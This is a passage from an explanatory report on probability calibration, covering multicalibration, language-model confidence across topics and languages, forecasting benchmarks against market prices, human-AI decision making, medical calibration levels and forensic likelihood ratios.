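Squaring every number, so that 0.1 becomes 0.01 and 0.5 becomes 0.25, keeps them in the same order, so the AUROC is still 0.74. The ROC curve does not change under any strictly increasing rescaling, and Dimitriadis and colleagues conclude that it measures only discrimination, not calibration. But the squared numbers are far too low. The ECE rises from 0 to 0.17, and the decider with a threshold of 0.4 no longer acts on anything, so her loss returns to 0.90. Taking square roots would restore the original numbers and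 undo both changes.

Resolution does not change either, because the same cases still share a number. Poor calibration is therefore the less serious fault, at least if someone has enough cases with known outcomes to work out the correction. Rescaling cannot repair a fact-finder that gives 0.3 to every report.

A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee that the ranking helps at a given threshold. The third fact-finder has an AUROC of only 0.63, because most of its reports are tied at 0.37, yet it is the one that saves the recall panel money.

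### What the decider already knows

So far the comparison has been with a decider who knows only the base rate. Most deciders know more, and a number that would help a stranger may tell them nothing. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration*, define the value of a piece of information as the most it can reduce the expected loss, compared with the best single action taken without it. For the decider with costs of 2 and 3, the second fact-finder is worth 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25 per case. The *marginal value* of the AI's information is then

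marginal value = value of the AI's and the person's information together − value of the person's information alone

If an engineer has already sorted the reports into the same two halves, her information is worth 0.25 with or without the fact-finder, so the fact-finder's marginal value is 0. An AI's marginal value can also exceed its standalone value. When a disease is rare and treatment requires a high probability of disease, the doctor's observations and the AI's analysis may justify treatment only when combined. Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can be any number from zero upwards.

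The assessment of a forecast can change considerably depending on what it is compared with. Siegert argues that the reference should be whatever forecast people would use if the one under test were unavailable, and that the long-run average is often a poor choice. He examined forecasts of European summer temperatures, using a score that extends the Brier score to quantities. Their resolution was 0.079 degrees against the long-run average, but 0.043 against a simple forecast based on the previous summer.

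The price of a prediction-market contract that pays out if an event happens is a probability. If that price is well calibrated, so is a copy of it, but the copy adds nothing for anyone who can see the price. ForecastBench, a running competition for AI forecasters, takes half its questions from prediction markets and similar forecasting sites. On its main leaderboard, these questions come with the price from ten days before the forecasts are due. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) reports that forecasts from GPT-4.5, then the best model on these questions, had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. GPT-4.5 submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

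In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated what a forecaster would score by copying the price shown. The competition's index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty, so that always answering 50 per cent scores about 50 and perfect forecasts score 100. In August 2026, copying the price would have scored 70.9, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries scored no higher than that. The organisers' own baseline models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so the price accounted for nearly all their apparent skill, and they still scored lower than copying it would have.

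Dominus's headline figure is that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were given, but the test behind it used the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent and more accurate. None of the 527 clearly beat that later price once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest were an AI system from the company Cassi and the median of a group of superforecasters (people with exceptional forecasting records), the same two that the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had compared a month earlier. Dominus also points out that a forecast that resembles the price may not have been copied from it.

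A forecast that scores worse than the market price may still contain information that the price does not reflect. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) tests for this by predicting the outcomes twice, from the price alone and then from the price and the forecast together, and measuring how much the fit improves. Across 25 rounds of ForecastBench, adding the models' forecasts raised the probability assigned to what happened by about 0.1 per cent on average. For superforecasters, who had also seen the prices, the increase was about 9 per cent, but that figure comes from a single round in 2024 with 23 people and 56 questions. In that round, a version of GPT-4o with the price in its prompt had the best Brier score among 130 model set-ups, but its forecasts added no measurable information to the price.

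*AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that searches the news and combines several forecasts of each event. On a set of questions from heavily traded markets, the system was less accurate than the market, but combining its forecasts with the market's was more accurate than using the market alone. For someone who already has the market price, the system is therefore more useful than a perfect copy of the market, even though the copy would have the better Brier score.

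A prediction that contains new information helps only if people use that information in their decisions. In an experiment with videos of faces, *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) found that the AI's predictions contained about 65 per cent of the available information value, while people's unaided decisions contained about 15 per cent. When people could see the AI's predictions, their decisions still contained only about 30 per cent.

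The opposite mistake is to count the same evidence twice, which Amin and colleagues call *correlation neglect*. Suppose a laboratory test has lowered the panel's probability for a group of products from 0.3 to 0.1. The fact-finder has read the same test and also reports 0.1. If the panel treats this report as independent evidence, it reduces its odds by the same factor again, from 1:9 to 7:243, a probability of 0.028. A panel with a threshold of 0.05 would then leave these products on sale and lose 1.90 on each, when recalling them would have cost 0.90 each. Both original numbers were calibrated, but the panel would have done better with only one of them.

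## For which groups of cases must the numbers hold?

Suppose the fact-finder gives a probability of 0.70 to each of 1,000 injury reports. Of these, 900 concern kitchen appliances, and defects caused 75 per cent of those injuries. The other 100 concern children's toys, and defects caused only 25 per cent of those. Defects therefore caused 675 + 25 = 700 of the 1,000 injuries. The probability is perfectly calibrated across all 1,000 reports, but it is 45 percentage points too high for the toys.

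The recall panel loses nothing by this, because its threshold is 0.1 and a recall is right at both 0.25 and 0.75. The decider with a threshold of 0.4 loses 2 on a false alarm and 3 on a miss, so acting on the toys loses her an average of 0.75 × 2 = 1.50 each, compared with 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 if she had left them alone. Her swap regret is still zero, because a swap has to change all her decisions to act, and acting was right for the 1,000 reports taken together. A rule that treated the toys separately would have reduced her total loss by 75.

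### Multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, proposed a stronger requirement. Someone first names a collection of groups, which may overlap. The fact-finder is *multicalibrated* for that collection if, for every group g in it and every value v that the fact-finder gives to members of g,

E[y | p = v and the case is in g] = v

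If the only group is "all cases", the requirement is ordinary calibration. With more groups, a hospital's report about an imported toy may belong to three of them, and the numbers have to be right on average in each group.

The motive for multicalibration was fairness. A lender might give everyone in a poor district the same low probability of repaying a mortgage, equal to the district's average. That probability is calibrated for the district, but residents who could easily repay don't get loans. If the lender can identify those residents from its data, and the collection of groups includes them as a group, multicalibration requires the lender to give them a higher probability.

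Some definitions of fairness instead require that people with the same outcome receive the same average prediction, whichever group they belong to. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues argue against this with an example of two cities. A forecaster gives one city a 0.8 chance of rain on each of ten days and the other a 0.2 chance. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The forecasts are as accurate as could be expected, but the dry days had a forecast of 0.8 in the first city and 0.2 in the second. This difference is not a sign of bias, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be dry.

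A fact-finder that isn't multicalibrated can be corrected by a simple loop:

1. Take every combination of a group and a stated number, such as "toys rated 0.70".
2. For each combination, find the gap between the observed frequency and the stated number.
3. Pick the combination with the largest value of (share of all cases) × gap².
4. Add the gap to the number for those cases, then start again, until all the remaining values are small.

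In the example, suppose the groups are "all reports" and "toys". The gap for all reports rated 0.70 is zero. The gap for toys is −0.45 and they make up a tenth of the cases, so their value is 0.1 × 0.45² = 0.02025. The first patch therefore lowers the toy ratings to 0.25. Only the 900 appliance reports are still rated 0.70, and defects caused 75 per cent of those injuries. The group of all reports now has a gap of 0.05 at that rating, with a value of 0.9 × 0.05² = 0.00225, so a second patch raises the appliance ratings to 0.75. Correcting one group can create a gap in another, so the loop has to recheck every combination after each patch.

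Each patch lowers the Brier score by exactly the value in step 3, because it removes the part of the patched cases' squared error that comes from the gap and leaves the rest unchanged. The two patches take the score from 0.21 to 0.18975 and then to 0.1875. Since the score can't go below zero, the loop must stop after at most 210 patches here if, for instance, each patch has to lower the score by at least 0.001. A practical version also rounds the numbers to a grid after each patch. For this version, *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (Detommaso et al., 2024) gives a limit of 4/α² rounds, where α is the tolerated error, so a tolerance of 0.1 means fewer than 400 rounds.

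Multicalibration protects groups with little loss of accuracy. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that one can make any predictor multicalibrated without raising its squared error by more than a small margin, which depends on the tolerance.

Multicalibration can still allow large errors in small groups. Under the definition that Detommaso and colleagues use, a group passes if its average squared gap is below the tolerance α divided by the group's share of the cases, which gives small groups more leeway. The toys have an average squared gap of 0.2025. With α = 0.03, their limit is 0.03/0.1 = 0.3, so the original 0.70 would pass despite its 45-point error. If toys made up only 1 per cent of the cases, α would have to be no more than about 0.002 to catch the same error. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues hold every group above a minimum size to the same error limit. Both versions make allowances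 for small groups because each group needs enough cases of its own with known outcomes. A supplier who advertises multicalibration should therefore state the tolerance and the size of the smallest group it protects.

### Topics and signs of doubt

Language models answer very different kinds of questions, so errors in their confidence on one kind can cancel errors on another. Detommaso and colleagues give the example of a model asked for the capitals of American states and for academic citations on theorems in functional analysis. Its confidence could be too low for every capital and too high for every citation, yet perfectly calibrated over the two groups combined.

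Questions typed into a chatbot don't come with columns for age and address, as a lender's table does, so the main challenge for Detommaso and colleagues was finding suitable groups. They clustered similar questions together and also asked the model itself yes-or-no questions about each prompt. Correcting the confidence scores within these groups gave better calibration and accuracy than existing methods. Some combinations of group and score can contain very few cases, which makes the corrections fit noise. They reduced this problem by correcting larger sets, such as all the cases in a group with scores at or below a given value.

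Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, studied individual claims in biographies written by language models. Standard corrections gave good calibration over all the claims, but not within groups defined by facts about the person described, such as sex. Methods that used the groups did better both within them and over all the claims.

A topic can itself hide errors that cancel. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, scored how likely the answers of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were to be right, and corrected the scores by topic. Among its answers on computer security with a corrected score between 0.7 and 0.8, the average score was 76.1 per cent and 74.7 per cent of the answers were right, which looks fine. But the model writes out its reasoning before it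 answers. Where the reasoning had weighed several plausible answers, only 50.0 per cent were right, and among the rest 90.6 per cent were. (There were fewer than 90 answers in this range, so the exact percentages are rough.)

They then added groups based on the reasoning. Another language model read each piece of reasoning and answered questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim. The table gives the Brier scores on questions not used for the corrections. MMLU and MMLU-Pro contain multiple-choice exam questions, and TriviaQA and PopQA contain short factual questions.

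| Correction | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| Over all answers | 0.137 | 0.184 | 0.209 | 0.148 |
| By topic | 0.127 | 0.163 | 0.185 | 0.114 |
| By reasoning | 0.113 | 0.141 | 0.164 | 0.125 |
| By topic and reasoning | 0.112 | 0.139 | 0.163 | 0.109 |

Most of the improvement came from the plain correction over all answers, but adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the score by a further 4.5 to 15.0 per cent. More surprisingly, correcting by reasoning alone also improved calibration within topics. Fedorova and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on how the model reasoned as well as on what it was asked. For the correction to work, the reasoning only has to correlate with the errors in both old and new cases, even if it does not faithfully record how the model reached its answer.

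### Languages

An injury report may arrive in any language. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested eight families of small open models in over 100 languages. They measured a model's confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. On exam questions in 15 languages, LLaMA3 had an expected calibration error of 4.6 per cent in English and an average of 23.1 per cent in the other languages. The error was 10.5 per cent in Portuguese and 33.1 per cent in Arabic. A manufacturer that had checked the model only in English would have learned very little about its calibration on Arabic reports.

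The gap varied a lot between models:

| Model | ECE in English | Average ECE in other languages |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3 | 4.6% | 23.1% |
| DeepSeek | 9.1% | 26.2% |
| Qwen2.5 | 15.8% | 21.2% |
| Qwen3 | 12.1% | 13.7% |
| Aya | 20.7% | 26.8% |
| Olmo3 | 28.7% | 27.2% |

Zhou and colleagues link the gap between languages to the training text. Qwen3, which was trained on 119 languages, has a smaller gap than the older Qwen2.5, which was trained on 29. Equal performance across languages is not enough, since Olmo3 is about equally bad in all of them.

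A low calibration error for a group doesn't prove that the numbers are useful there, either. LLaMA3's calibration error in Yoruba was 8.2 per cent, much lower than in German or Spanish. But the model answered 27.4 per cent of the Yoruba questions correctly, when guessing among four options would give 25 per cent, and its confidence hardly separated right answers from wrong ones (an AUROC of 0.58).

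### Hard and easy questions

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 for the same pattern. The results of such a study depend on how the researchers decide which questions are hard. If they call a question hard because the models got it wrong, they will find overconfidence on hard questions even if the models are well calibrated.

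Their test, LifeEval, avoids this problem. The model is given a person's sex and current age, guesses their age at death, and states how likely the guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables give the actual probability for any guess. The difficulty is clear from the question, because a guess is less likely to be within one year of the truth than within twenty.

With a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2 per cent and the actual probability was 9.6 per cent. With a margin of twenty years, their average confidence was 80.5 per cent and the actual probability was 92.0 per cent. The models lowered their confidence for the harder questions, but not nearly enough.

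The average combines two kinds of model with very different results. The correlation between stated confidence and actual probability was 0.94 among the five models that reason at length before answering, and 0.48 among the six ordinary chat models. Michael and colleagues also measured how fast overconfidence rose with difficulty. A slope of 1 means roughly that confidence doesn't respond to difficulty. The average slope was 0.17 for the reasoning models and 0.73 for the chat models, with Claude Haiku 3 at 0.996. GPT-4o is perhaps the most instructive case. Its average confidence of 59.8 per cent was only about five points above its actual 54.5 per cent, but its slope was 0.60, so separate figures for hard and easy questions would have looked much worse than its overall figure.

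### A single case

One could keep dividing the groups, splitting toys into wooden and electric ones, and electric toys by factory and year. The panel has to decide about one product, so it would like the probability for that product alone.

Suppose 400 injury reports are split evenly between kettles and toasters, with old and new products equally common in each group. Defects caused 40 per cent of the kettle injuries and 60 per cent of the toaster injuries. They also caused 30 per cent of the injuries from new products and 70 per cent of those from old ones. One fact-finder bases the probability of a defect only on the type of product, and another bases it only on the product's age. For an old kettle, the first gives 0.4 and the second 0.7, and both are perfectly calibrated. These frequencies don't determine which figure is closer to the rate among old kettles, which could be anything from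 40 to 80 per cent.

Philosophers of probability call this the *reference-class problem*. A single case belongs to many classes, each with its own frequency, and the frequencies alone don't determine which one applies to it. A narrower class seems more relevant but contains fewer cases, and the narrowest contains only the case itself, so its frequency is 0 or 1. Detommaso and colleagues make this point about a fixed question and answer, which is either right or wrong, and it applies equally to an injury that has already happened. They add that learning the exact probability for every possible case would generally require seeing every possible case.

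Multicalibration is an intermediate standard. If a multicalibrated fact-finder gives the old kettle 0.7, then 0.7 is right on average in every named group that includes the kettle. If "old kettles" is one of the named groups, both fact-finders above would have to change their numbers to the rate for old kettles.

One can also ask how much variation a calibrated number conceals. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, use a split of the Brier score that goes one step further than Murphy's. Let r be the true rate among cases identical in everything the model can read, and q the average of r over all cases that received the same number p. Then

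Brier score = average of (p − q)² + average of (q − r)² + average of r(1 − r)

The first term is the calibration error. The second is the *grouping loss*, which comes from giving the same number to cases with different rates. The third would remain even if the model's number for each case were equal to r. For the 1,000 reports rated 0.70, the three terms are 0, 0.0225 and 0.1875 if r depends only on whether a report is about an appliance or a toy. The two patches removed exactly the grouping loss.

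Grouping loss can be large. Perez-Lebel and colleagues imagine a calibrated model that gives a group of patients a 0.6 probability of cancer, when some certainly have it and the others have a 0.2 probability. If the two kinds are equally common, the Brier score is 0.24, of which 0.16 is grouping loss. Neither the score nor a reliability diagram would reveal this loss.

Nobody can observe r, but an analyst can find a lower limit for the grouping loss by taking the cases that received the same number and dividing them into regions by their features. If the cases rated 0.7 fall into two equal regions with rates of 0.6 and 0.8, the grouping loss among them is at least 0.1² = 0.01. Differences within each region would add to it. Perez-Lebel and colleagues used this method to find grouping loss in widely used image and language models, especially on data unlike the models' training data. Like multicalibration,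 the method detects only differences between the chosen regions.

### Who chooses the groups

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues would require calibration for any group whose members can be identified from the data by a reasonably simple rule, such as a combination of four attributes. They imagine an auditor who waits until the outcomes are known and then produces a set of people who did better than predicted. The model may have been wrong about these people, or they may have been lucky. The result counts against the model if a simple rule could have picked them out beforehand, because the predictions should have reflected that rule. It does not if the auditor could pick them out only by looking at the outcomes.

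This still leaves a vast number of possible groups, so someone has to choose which ones to require. Fedorova and colleagues distinguish two reasons for including a group. Some groups, such as medical questions, are "externally important" because errors there would have serious consequences. Others are "internally important" because they expose errors that the existing groups miss. The groups based on reasoning are of the second kind, since nobody specifically needs the numbers to hold for answers whose reasoning contains a change of mind. Fedorova and colleagues prove that, with a patching method like the one above, adding groups can lower the final Brier score only if those groups are internally important, and even then it may not.

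The developer can search for internally important groups, since the search needs only data. External importance is a judgement about consequences, and the developer has a reason to judge it badly, because calibration is easiest to promise for groups in which the model already does well. The recall panel should therefore name some groups itself, and any feature that changes how serious an error is should define a group. If a missed defect is more serious in a car seat than in a toaster, for example, calibration within each type of product protects the panel where overall calibration doesn't, because the argument that rules out regret then applies to each type separately.

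Naming a group in a calibration standard doesn't help if the records about that group are wrong. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues set aside the problem of biased data. If investigators have tended to blame the user when a cheap product hurt someone, a fact-finder calibrated on their findings for cheap products will reproduce that tendency exactly.

### When the decider knows something the model does not

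Panel members' own opinions also divide the cases into groups, which the supplier can't see. For example, an engineer who has handled the broken product in each case may strongly suspect a defect in some cases and not in others. The fact-finder's numbers may not hold within those groups.

Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez (2023), in *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, assume that if a sensible person would, for example, recall a product at given levels of her own and the AI's confidence, she would also recall it if either level were higher. They prove that in some situations every decision rule that fits this assumption is worse than the best possible rule, even though the AI is perfectly calibrated and the person's own confidence is a sound guide.

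Their proof uses a pattern like the following. Suppose there are 600 reports, 100 for each filled cell, and each cell gives the share of injuries that a defect caused.

| Engineer's own suspicion | Fact-finder gives 0.15 | Fact-finder gives 0.20 | Fact-finder gives 0.35 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 | – | – | 0.05 |
| Medium | 0.05 | 0.35 | – | 0.20 |
| High | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
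| All | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.35 | |

The bottom row shows that the fact-finder is perfectly calibrated. The last column shows that defects are more common where the engineer is more suspicious. In the middle column, where the fact-finder gives 0.20, the engineer should recall the product if her suspicion is medium but leave it on sale if her suspicion is high. No reasonable person would try that rule. The best sensible rule is to recall the products in both of those cells, along with the other two cells at 0.35. Under that rule, the panel takes an unnecessary loss of 0.50 on each of 100 products.

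A better model might not solve this. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez show that the same thing can happen even when the AI reports the exact probability given everything it has read, because the engineer's suspicion depends on information the AI has not read.

Multicalibration with the person's levels of confidence as the groups does solve the problem. The fact-finder then has to be right on average within each row of the table, so it would give 0.05 or 0.35 in each cell. The panel could apply its threshold of 0.1 directly, because the number would already include whatever the engineer's suspicion adds. Since each case falls into only one level, an analyst can correct each level separately, without the patching loop. But the engineer has to state her opinion before she sees the fact-finder's number, and the fact-finder has to use that opinion.

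Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez looked for such conflicts in existing data on 471 Americans, who judged paintings, sarcastic comments, photographs of cities and people's incomes before and after seeing an AI's confidence. The higher the AI's number, the more people raised their own. But in three of the four tasks, the actual frequency sometimes fell as the AI's number rose, as in the middle column of the table. The cities task had only one minor violation, and it was also the only task in which people with the AI's help did better than the AI alone. This is weak evidence of a link, because the four tasks differ in many other respects, and the two researchers called for an experiment.

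*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) reports an experiment in which 703 people played a card game. In each of 24 rounds, a player saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 and guessed the colour of a card drawn from the pile. The player then saw an AI's probability that the card was red and could change the guess. The AI was perfectly calibrated by design, and the experimenters controlled which cards the players saw. In one group, the visible cards were misleading in the same direction as the AI's number, so if the number was too high for that pile, the player also saw too many red cards. In the other groups, the cards were misleading in the opposite direction or not deliberately misleading.

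In the second and third arrangements, players whose first guess had been wrong ended up with the better guess more often, by at least 15 percentage points. The AI was equally well calibrated in every arrangement. But part of the difference may have a simpler explanation, because an AI whose errors point the same way as the player's will contradict a wrong guess less often.

In a cleaner test, another group of players saw cards chosen in the same way as in the worst arrangement, but the experimenters had corrected the AI's numbers within levels of player confidence, using data from 302 other people. The largest conflict between the two kinds of confidence fell from 0.20 to 0.12, and players chose the better colour about 2 percentage points more often. The evidence for a gain was strong where the first guess had been right and weak where it had been wrong. The correction had an effect in the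 direction the theory predicts, but the benefit so far is small.

Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that a calibrated probability is directly trustworthy only for a decider who knows nothing relevant beyond what the model knows. In that case, they expect automation to produce the best decisions, and the remaining problem is to persuade people to rely on the number. A person who does know something more can make worse decisions by trusting the number over her own knowledge. In the extreme case, her private information determines the answer and the model's information is worthless, yet the model can still be perfectly calibrated by giving the base rate every time.

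Ideally, the combined number would be calibrated for everything the model and the person each know. This is impractical with photographs or long documents because there are too many possible combinations. Hullman and colleagues suggest calibrating to the two predictions instead. Among cases where the person's own probability was h, the model's was m and the combined number is p, the claim should then be true in a fraction p. The recall panel would need to record each engineer's probability before she sees the fact-finder's number, and what investigators later find. A correction fitted to one engineer's opinions may be wrong for a colleague who notices different things.

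## What do medicine, forensic science and weather forecasting require of a probability?

Doctors, forensic scientists and weather forecasters gave people probabilities to act on long before language models existed. Of the three fields, medicine has the most detailed account of how good these probabilities have to be.

### Four levels of calibration in medicine

Doctors use risk models, usually formulas fitted to past patients' records, to estimate the chance that someone has or will develop a disease. In *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues (2016) distinguish four levels of calibration, each stricter than the one before.

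| Level | What must hold | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | The average stated risk equals the overall event rate | Compare the two, or estimate the calibration intercept |
| Weak | The risks are also neither too extreme nor too timid | Intercept of 0 and slope of 1 |
| Moderate | Among patients given a risk of v, a fraction v have the event | Calibration curve |
| Strong | The stated risk equals the event rate for every combination of patient features | Compare the two for each combination |

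The intercept a and the slope b come from fitting a straight line to past cases on the scale of log-odds, where the log-odds of p are ln(p/(1 − p)):

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the stated probability

To test mean calibration, the analyst fixes b at 1 and estimates a. A positive a means that the stated risks are too low on average. To test weak calibration, she estimates both a and b. A slope b below 1 means that the high risks are too high and the low risks too low, which is typical of a model fitted too closely to a small set of patients.

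The fact-finder's record on the twenty past injuries comes close to passing the first test, since its average stated probability was 0.325 and defects caused 35 per cent of the injuries. It does badly on the second. The fitted slope is about 0.41, and the line would change a stated 0.05 to about 0.20 and a stated 0.80 to about 0.59. (Twenty cases are far too few to estimate a slope with any precision.)

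A model can pass the second test and still give wrong probabilities over part of its range, because the test fits a straight line and can miss errors that follow a curve. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on the logarithm of a blood marker, then fitted a model that used the marker's raw value. The intercept was exactly 0 and the slope exactly 1, yet a flexible curve through the same data showed clear errors. Standard fitting methods guarantee these values on the data used to build the model, so reporting them for that data is not evidence that the model is well calibrated.

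Moderate calibration is calibration in the ordinary sense, and a reliability diagram is one way to test it. The 0.70 ratings given to the 1,000 injury reports were moderately but not strongly calibrated, because the observed rate was 75 per cent for appliances and 25 per cent for toys.

Strong calibration would let a doctor give each patient an accurate risk for people with the same features, but Van Calster and colleagues consider it "utopic". The model would have to capture every nonlinear effect and every interaction between features, and measurement errors would have to be harmless. Nobody could verify it either. In their simulations, four features with three values each gave 81 combinations. With 100 patients, many combinations had only one patient, so the observed rate for those was 0 or 1. Even a model built on 10,000 patients and tested on another 10,000 missed the true rates for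 some combinations. Predicted and true rates matched nearly perfectly only when the model was built on 10 million patients and tested on another 10 million. They add that aiming for strong calibration can backfire, because it encourages complicated models that fit noise.

A fact-finder that reads free text is in a worse position because few injury reports are alike. Multicalibration, which requires probabilities to be calibrated within specified groups, is a more realistic step beyond moderate calibration.

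### Better than treating everyone or no one

Van Calster and colleagues think moderate calibration is enough because it guarantees that using the model does no harm, in a specific sense. They measure usefulness by *net benefit*. At a threshold t, with N cases,

net benefit = (true positives / N) − (false positives / N) × t/(1 − t)

When the decider acts, the case is a true positive if the claim is true and a false positive if it is false. The factor t/(1 − t) converts false positives into the same unit as true positives. For the recall panel, whose threshold is 0.1, the factor is 1/9.

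*Decision curve analysis* plots net benefit against the threshold and compares the model with two policies that need no model, treating everyone and treating no one. For example, with the calibrated fact-finder that gives 0.02 to a fifth of the reports and 0.37 to the rest, the panel recalls 800 of 1,000 products, 296 of them defective and 504 sound. The net benefit is 0.296 − 0.504/9 = 0.240. Recalling everything would give 0.300 − 0.700/9 = 0.222, and recalling nothing gives 0. The gain of 0.018 over recalling everything equals the 0.16 per case by which this fact-finder reduced the panel's loss, divided by 9, the loss from one missed defect.

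If a model is moderately calibrated, its net benefit is never lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one. Someone who takes calibrated probabilities at face value has zero swap regret, meaning they couldn't do better on average by consistently replacing one action with another. Switching to either policy is a replacement of this kind.

A weakly calibrated model has no such guarantee. In one simulation, an overfitted model did worse than the default policies at some thresholds. Recalibrating it to the moderate level fixed this, but the true model, which was strongly calibrated, did better still.

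"No harm" is a low bar, however, since a fact-finder that gives every report 0.3 clears it too.

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) sets out a 27-item checklist that researchers are expected to follow when they publish a medical risk model, whether it uses traditional statistics or machine learning. They should name every measure and plot they used to evaluate the model, such as those for calibration, and describe any recalibration, overall or for particular groups. They should also report results with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups, and identify differences between the patients used to build the model and those used to test it.

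These are rules about reporting. Collins and colleagues say that the checklist does not prescribe how to develop or evaluate a model and is not a tool for judging quality. A paper can follow every item and still describe a badly calibrated model. They also say that there is no such thing as a validated prediction model, and prefer to speak of evaluating a model rather than validating it.

### The likelihood ratio in forensic science

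A forensic expert is in a different position from a doctor's risk model. She has examined one piece of evidence, such as a recording or a bullet, and the court will hear many others. Much of the field therefore wants her to report how strongly her evidence favours one proposition over another, and to leave the probability of guilt, or even of a match, to the court. The measure of strength is the *likelihood ratio*:

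likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the first proposition is true / probability of the evidence if the second is true

Suppose a laboratory finds a certain kind of crack in a broken product. Such cracks appear in 60 per cent of the injuries that defects cause and in 5 per cent of the others. The likelihood ratio is 0.60/0.05 = 12. Bayes' rule, in its simplest form, shows what to do with it:

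prior odds × likelihood ratio = posterior odds

If the panel thought beforehand that the probability of a defect was 0.2, its prior odds were 1 to 4. Multiplying these by the laboratory's likelihood ratio of 12 gives posterior odds of 12 to 4, a probability of 0.75. If the panel had started from 0.005, its prior odds would have been 1 to 199. The same finding would give posterior odds of 12 to 199, a probability of about 0.057, and the panel would leave the product on sale. Reading the 12 as "twelve to one that there was a defect" would give 0.92, which is right only for someone who began with even odds.

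*Honey authenticity* proposes this kind of reporting for tests of adulterated honey. It gives the usual reason for leaving out the prior, which is that the choice of prior strongly affects the result and would add a subjective element to what should be an objective statement.

Likelihood ratios can be calibrated or miscalibrated, like probabilities. A ratio of 12 is calibrated if it turns up twelve times as often when the first proposition is true as when the second is. The usual overall score is the *log-likelihood-ratio cost*, or Cllr:

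Cllr = ½ × [average of log₂(1 + 1/LR) over cases where the first proposition is true + average of log₂(1 + LR) over cases where the second is true]

Lower scores are better. A system that always reports a likelihood ratio of 1 provides no information and scores exactly 1. A ratio of 12 receives a penalty of about 0.12 when it supports the true hypothesis and 3.70 when it supports the false one.

Suppose a system reports a likelihood ratio of either 12 or 1/12 and favours the true proposition in 12 cases out of 13, whichever proposition is true. It is perfectly calibrated, and its Cllr is about 0.39. If it reported 100,000 and 1/100,000 in the same cases, it would distinguish the two kinds of case equally well, but its Cllr would be about 1.28, and a court would be better off without its evidence.

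*An overview of log likelihood ratio cost in forensic science* (van Lierop, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) explains how to split Cllr much as Murphy split the Brier score. An analyst replaces the system's likelihood ratios with the best-calibrated values that keep the cases in the same order, then computes Cllr again. The new score measures how well the system discriminates, and the drop from the original score measures its miscalibration. For the exaggerating system, the new score is 0.39 and the drop is 0.89.

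It is unclear what counts as a good score. Van Lierop and colleagues reviewed 136 publications on automated systems and found that 80 reported a Cllr, but none of the publications on DNA did. The best values per dataset ranged from 0.0002 to 0.98 for speaker recognition and from 0.12 to 1.66 for face recognition. The reviewers attribute much of the difficulty of judging a score to studies using different datasets, and call for shared ones.

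### What forensic experts must show

*Consensus on validation of forensic voice comparison* (Morrison, Enzinger and colleagues, 2021) sets the most demanding calibration requirements of these documents. A court may want to know whether the speaker on an intercepted call is the defendant. The paper recommends that the practitioner first state the two propositions, that the speaker is the defendant and that the speaker is someone else from a specified population. The system should end with a calibration stage, fitted to recordings that resemble those in the case in their speakers and conditions, including background noise and length. The practitioner should then test the system on pairs of recordings from speakers not used in that fitting, without inputting whether each pair comes from the same speaker.

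The examiner should report the Cllr and a *Tippett plot*, which shows the spread of the likelihood ratios for same-speaker and different-speaker pairs. If the results are miscalibrated, or if she can't obtain suitable test data, she should not run the system on the case. A ratio far outside the range seen in testing is also suspect. If the tests produced ratios between 1/1,000 and 100 and the case produces 10,000, the likely explanation is a mistake.

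Morrison and colleagues are much more lenient about sharpness. They consider 1 the only logically justified Cllr limit, because even weak evidence can matter when combined with other evidence. A Cllr below 1 doesn't prove good calibration, so the practitioner still has to inspect the plot. In one example with artificial data, adding a calibration stage to a system lowered its Cllr from 1.068 to 0.698.

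These are recommendations. Under the international standard for all forensic disciplines, ISO's *Forensic sciences — Part 4* (2025), methods of interpretation "shall" be suitable for their intended use but only "should" be supported by relevant validation studies. In *A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences*, Morrison, Elliot and colleagues (2025) present calibration under casework conditions as part of their own approach to meeting the standard.

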